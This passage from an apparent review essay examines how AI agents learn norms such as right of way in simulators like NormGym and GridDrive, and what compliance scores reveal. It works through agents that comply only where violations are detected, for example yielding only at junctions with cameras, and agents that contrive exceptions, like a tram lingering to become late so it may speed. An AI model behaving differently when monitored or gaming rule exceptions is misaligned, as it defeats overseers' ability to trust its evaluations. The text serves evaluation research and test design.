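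Li and colleagues acknowledge that they trained only a small model and that NormGym is simpler than real communities. Its norms never change, its sanctions are public and immediate, and its residents follow scripts. In real communities, feedback may be noisy, people differ in how they behave, and several norms may apply at once. For right of way, the most important simplification is that each NormGym community has only one norm, so a newcomer never has to discover which norm takes priority, such as whether a task outranks rank, as in Busy Barracks.

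### Inferring norms from conduct alone

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a learner around the evidence that the language models neglect. It needs no sanctions. It assumes that the others share a set of norms and follow them while pursuing their own interests, so when somebody gives up an easy reward, a norm is a likely reason. After each action it updates its belief in every candidate norm by Bayes' rule:

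P(norm | action) ∝ P(action | norm) × P(norm).

Suppose a learner in NormGym thinks it equally likely that agents may use any door and that each group has its own. If agents picked doors at random, an orange agent would use the left door a third of the time. If the group norm held and everybody complied, it would always use the left door. Each exit that fits the group norm therefore triples the odds in favour of that norm, and after three such exits the odds are 27 to 1, without anyone having broken the norm.

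In the experiment, agents gathered apples beside a river that needed cleaning. Three experienced agents followed five norms, and the learner had a list of 68 candidates. After 300 steps it had found 83% of the true norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true, or roughly four out of about 13. One reason is that the learner could mistake a state that never occurred for a forbidden one. Because the cleaners kept the river fairly clean, it concluded that nobody was allowed to move when the river was very dirty. Claude Opus 5 also inferred surplus rules in NormGym.

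The results are not directly comparable, because this learner received a list that contained the right answers, while the language models had to put the norm into words themselves. A similar program would still be useful in NormGym. It could start with all 50 norms and rule out each one that the observed moves and sanctions contradict. This would show how soon the evidence in the café is enough to identify the norm, and how much of that evidence the language models fail to use.

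Duties were harder to learn than bans. One of the five norms required a farmer to pay a cleaner in apples, and the learner's average confidence in it was only 0.4 after 300 steps. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay, and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty did not exist. In another experiment, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan replaced agents that died with newcomers. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the duties did not reliably survive even when agents lived for 600. A duty to yield could be just as easy to lose, because a newcomer can observe it only when two agents meet and one of them has priority.

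## What a compliance score shows

An agent that yields correctly in every test encounter may have learned the norm, or only which moves are penalised, or only how to keep clear of other vehicles. All three usually produce the same behaviour in ordinary traffic but different behaviour when the penalty, the danger or the rule changes, so what a score shows depends on which of these the experimenter varied.

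### The penalty as a price

Suppose that a vehicle loses 2 points whenever it yields and 3 points whenever the simulator catches it failing to yield. If the simulator catches every violation, yielding is cheaper and a reward-maximising agent complies. If it catches only half, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points, and the same agent breaks the rule. In general, such an agent yields only if

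p × F > c,

where p is the probability of being caught, F is the penalty and c is what the agent loses by yielding. With these numbers, p has to exceed two-thirds.

The risk of a crash adds to the expected loss from going first. With a 20% chance of a collision that loses the agent 5 points, the expected loss rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points and the agent yields after all. Neither the penalty nor the danger would have been enough alone, so a perfect record in dangerous encounters would be little evidence of how the agent behaves in safe ones.

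*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) compares agents trained with penalties to drivers who slow down for a speed camera and speed up after it. It argues that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty to be weighed against gains. A large enough gain outweighs the penalty, and training applies the penalty only when somebody notices the violation.

Raising the penalty does not help if the agent can tell when it is being watched. Suppose that half of all junctions have cameras, which catch every violation there. The average loss per encounter would be:

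| Policy | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 2 | 2 |
| Never yield | 1.5 | 5 |
| Yield only at junctions with cameras | 1 | 1 |

The higher penalty makes yielding the better choice for a vehicle that cannot see the cameras. A vehicle that can see them does best by yielding only at junctions that have them, whatever the penalty. That vehicle would get a perfect compliance score in a test with cameras at every junction.

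This problem is less severe in simulators such as GridDrive and NormGym, which check every move during training. An agent there never earns reward from an unnoticed violation, so training gives it no incentive to learn when it is being checked. But training also doesn't show what the agent would do if the checks stopped.

### When a violation ends the episode

In GridDrive, a vehicle that breaks the speed rule loses 1 point and the episode ends. If it would otherwise have earned another 10 points, the violation reduces its total by 11. A violation that ends the episode therefore reduces the agent's expected total by F + V, where F is the penalty and V is the reward the agent could still have expected to collect.

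An agent loses fewer points by breaking the rule late in the episode, when it has less left to earn. With the same penalty, an agent with half a point left to earn would lose only 1.5 points. If yielding would lose it 2 points, it would comply early in the episode and break the rule near the end. An experimenter can check for this by plotting violations against the time remaining.

The reward lost through a violation also varies between rule sets. Sovrano and colleagues' baseline GridDrive agent earned more than eight times as much reward per episode under the Easy rules as under the Hard rules. An early mistake therefore loses an agent far more reward under the Easy rules, although the nominal penalty is the same.

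A GridDrive vehicle never gains by knowingly breaking the speed limit, because it receives the penalty instead of its reward for speed. The potential loss matters when the vehicle is unsure of the limit. Suppose it can earn a guaranteed 0.25 points at speed 3 or try for 0.75 at speed 9. With 10 points still to come, speed 9 is worth trying only if the chance that it is illegal is below about 4%. On the last step, the threshold is 29%. An ambulance that has not yet learned that it is exempt therefore has little incentive to test the limit early in an episode.

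NormGym lets the episode continue after a violation. Li and colleagues set the penalty at 20 points because a forbidden short cut could save at most 10 in a 100-step episode. An agent that knows a compliant route therefore never gains by taking a forbidden one to the same goals. But if it knows no compliant route, it may still gain by breaking the norm once, because it would lose more points by waiting for the whole episode.

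The language models' instructions include these rewards and penalties. A model that inferred the norm and aimed only to maximize points would comply, so a high score in NormGym is good evidence that the model has inferred the norm but does not show why it complies.

### What totals and crash counts hide

Two agents can earn nearly the same total score while breaking a norm at very different rates. In Neufeld's small Pac-Man maze, the agent trained with penalties ate a sixth as many ghosts as the agent trained without them, but its average score was less than 2% lower. Eating fewer ghosts lowered its score by about 142 points per game, but winning more often raised it by about 135, because a win adds 500 points and a loss subtracts 500.

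An average compliance rate can also hide a complete failure on a rare exception. If one encounter in 200 involves an ambulance, an agent that never yields to ambulances but complies in all other encounters has a compliance rate of 99.5%. Even a perfect record on a small sample doesn't show that an agent always complies. An agent that fails in 3% of encounters has about a 5% chance of completing 100 independent encounters without a violation.

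Violation counts also miss norm avoidance, as when Alcaraz's taxi waited until evening so that it could speed legally. In another of his examples, a tram may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. It waits at a stop to collect more passengers, becomes late, and then speeds with a violation count of zero. Under the two-rule sheet from Busy Barracks, an agent could do something similar by accepting a trivial errand just before it met an agent of higher rank.

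Alcaraz holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made that exception less likely. His methods rank avoiding these exceptions just below avoiding violations. He tested them on six small decision problems, including the tram. The policy that maximised reward behaved correctly in one, and his best method did so in all six. He built the problems to illustrate the distinctions his methods draw, so the result demonstrates the idea but doesn't show how well it would work in traffic.

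A low collision count is even weaker evidence that vehicles respect right of way. Two vehicles avoid a crash if either gives way, so a vehicle that always pushes in can break the rule in every encounter without colliding, provided the others brake. The cars in Capasso and colleagues' study showed signs of this gap between avoiding crashes and following the rule. They nearly always reached their goals but sometimes crossed out of turn when they all arrived at the largest junction together.

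### Tests that separate the explanations

Suppose a vehicle has always yielded to ambulances coming from its right. The table shows what each of four possible explanations for this behavior predicts when an experimenter changes one thing.

| Change | Fixed habit | Collision avoidance | Penalty avoidance | Following the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle and the ambulance swap properties. | Yields | Yields | Goes first | Goes first |
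| The norm still requires yielding, but there is no danger. | Yields | Goes first | Yields | Yields |
| The norm remains in force, but the agent knows there is no penalty. | Yields | Yields | Goes first | Yields |

No single row identifies an agent that follows the norm, but the three together do, at least among these explanations.

To swap properties cleanly, an experimenter would replay an episode with the same starting positions and goals, and exchange only the two agents' properties. Li and colleagues change the newcomer's social group between tests, but they also change the starting positions and goals, so a different result may come from a different route. Social group matters in only seven of their 50 norms, and none of those seven determines which of two agents must yield.

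Many of NormGym's norms, such as bans on particular doors, have nothing to do with safety. Li and colleagues build each test to create a conflict with the norm, for example by sending the newcomer to a seat near the bottom door when that door is forbidden. When their planning program has no access to the norm, it predicts its neighbours' next moves and tries to avoid collisions, but it failed every test. Avoiding collisions is therefore not enough for a good score on these tests.

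A right-of-way version needs a norm that applies even when nobody is at risk, such as a red light at an empty junction. The German priority rule, as Maierhofer and colleagues formalised it, would not work, because a vehicle that leaves a safe gap does not break the rule.

Switching off the penalty during a test does not change the behavior of an agent that has stopped learning, because its policy depends on estimates from training and it cannot detect the change. The experimenter has to tell the agent that the penalty is off or let it continue learning. The experimenter also has to indicate that the norm is still in force, since the agent could reasonably infer from the end of penalties that the norm no longer applies.

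Neufeld tested the same agents with and without the filter that blocks forbidden moves. This measures how much of the norm the agents had learned, but not whether they would still comply if they had learned that violations carried no penalty.

Li and colleagues removed penalties during training instead. The networks could still observe the sanctions but broke the norm in most café tests, so seeing sanctions without a penalty was not enough to make them comply. An experimenter could run the test in the table on the language models by changing the instructions to say that the norm still applies but violations no longer lose points.

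An experimenter could reverse the exception on the two-rule sheet from Busy Barracks, so that rank prevails over tasks, without changing the map. The correct decision would change only when an untasked agent met a tasked agent of lower rank. If agents had ranks from 1 to 4 and every combination of rank and task status were equally likely, this would affect about 19% of encounters. An agent that understood the change would reverse its decisions in those encounters and keep the rest the same.

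Pac-Man went back to eating ghosts when Neufeld permitted it, but the permission also removed the penalty, so an agent that only avoided penalties would have done the same. To tell whether an agent is following the rule or only avoiding penalties, an experimenter would have to change the written rule before changing the penalties. This works only if the agent can read the rule or otherwise observe the change, as in Alcaraz's taxi variant with altered norms.

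An agent can memorise the right answer for each combination of properties without learning the underlying rule. To check for this, an experimenter could train it on most combinations of rank and task status, but save encounters between a tasked agent of rank 2 and an untasked agent of rank 4 for testing. An agent that had learned the rule from other pairs would apply it correctly in these encounters, while one that had memorised pairs would be right only by chance.

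GridDrive randomises roads and vehicle properties in every episode, so agents probably meet some new combinations by chance. Sovrano and colleagues report total reward without separating new combinations from familiar ones. NormGym's unseen layouts test a different kind of generalisation, because they change the map but keep the norm. Claude Opus 5 lost only four percentage points on these layouts, which suggests that it had not just memorised routes through the café.

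### Does compliance under penalty count as following a norm?

An agent may pass the first two tests in the table but stop yielding when it learns that violations carry no penalty. Researchers disagree about whether such an agent was following the norm before it learned this.

One view is that only reliable behaviour matters. An ambulance crew benefits equally whether a van yields to avoid a penalty or because the rule requires it. Neufeld defines an "ethical" policy as one that no other policy beats on expected penalties, without reference to the agent's reasons. People already accept this for some traffic rules. Even Baum and colleagues allow that a driver in a hurry may occasionally pay a speeding fine, and that an autonomous vehicle should arguably weigh small risks against progress.

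Baum and colleagues require more for other norms, which they argue exclude certain gains from counting as reasons at all. Their example is an email agent that must keep messages confidential while it negotiates a deal. Closing the deal is no reason to disclose a message, however valuable the deal is. The norm may still give way to another norm, for instance if a message reveals a threat to somebody's safety. By the same reasoning, an emergency would justify an ambulance crossing a red light, but the profit from a delivery wouldn't.

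If the simulator catches every violation and deducts 3 points for each, an agent that weighs the penalty against the loss from yielding will yield whenever it would lose only 2 points. Its compliance score will be perfect until it carries a delivery that would lose 5 points by waiting, at which point it will stop yielding. An agent that ignores what it would gain by violating the rule would still yield.

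Those who care only about behaviour can reply that a designer can stop a gain from outweighing the norm by ranking compliance strictly above the agent's task, as in a lexicographic ordering. Baum and colleagues accept this, but object that a strict ordering fixes the same priorities in every context, that practical methods allow some tolerance, and that the agent still learns only from violations somebody noticed.

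The objection about context is weak against Neufeld's system. The prover determines which norm prevails in each situation before the agent receives a penalty, so exceptions can depend on context. Only the order between the norms and the task is fixed, which is close to the exclusion Baum and colleagues want. The other objections are harder to answer. A strict ordering can keep a car in its garage, and a tolerance allows some violations.

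The stricter standard may also be impossible to test. Baum and colleagues argue that no behavioural test can show how an agent acts when nobody would notice, because observing it changes the situation. For norms that no gain should outweigh, they propose removing the option to violate them. This prevents violations but doesn't show whether the agent would follow the norm if it could break it, and a barrier at a junction would still have to open for ambulances. Their argument is also about what training favours, and they accept that something like a genuine constraint might emerge inside a network. It therefore doesn't show that every agent trained with penalties would break a norm for a large enough gain.

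Another possible requirement is that the agent be ready to enforce the norm. Li and colleagues adopt an account of normative competence in which an agent adjusts both its own compliance and its sanctioning of others. They give the example of a new care-home worker, whom people expect to learn the local rules and help enforce them. The argument for this requirement is that objecting to another's violation usually does nothing for an agent's own task, so an agent that objects anyway seems to treat the norm as a standard for everyone and not just as a burden on itself.

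However, a designer can reward enforcement too. The berry-foraging agents of Köster and colleagues earned points for punishing taboo-breakers, so they may have punished only for the points, just as an agent may comply only for a reward. Enforcement is also a poor requirement for right of way, because a driver can respect the rules without authority to punish others. NormGym does not test enforcement, since the newcomer can only move or wait. The small model that Li and colleagues trained became good at judging other agents' moves but still failed most of its own tests, so an agent that recognises violations may still commit them.

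Experimenters can make the disagreement more concrete by varying how much reward an agent loses when it yields. If the penalty for not yielding is 3 and detection is certain, an agent that simply weighs the penalty against this loss should stop yielding once the loss exceeds 3. If it still yields at losses of 5, 10 and 50, the known penalty no longer explains its behaviour. This would not prove that the agent disregards gains altogether, since it might still stop yielding at 100. But it would show how large a loss the agent accepted to follow the norm, which a compliance rate measured at a single loss cannot show.
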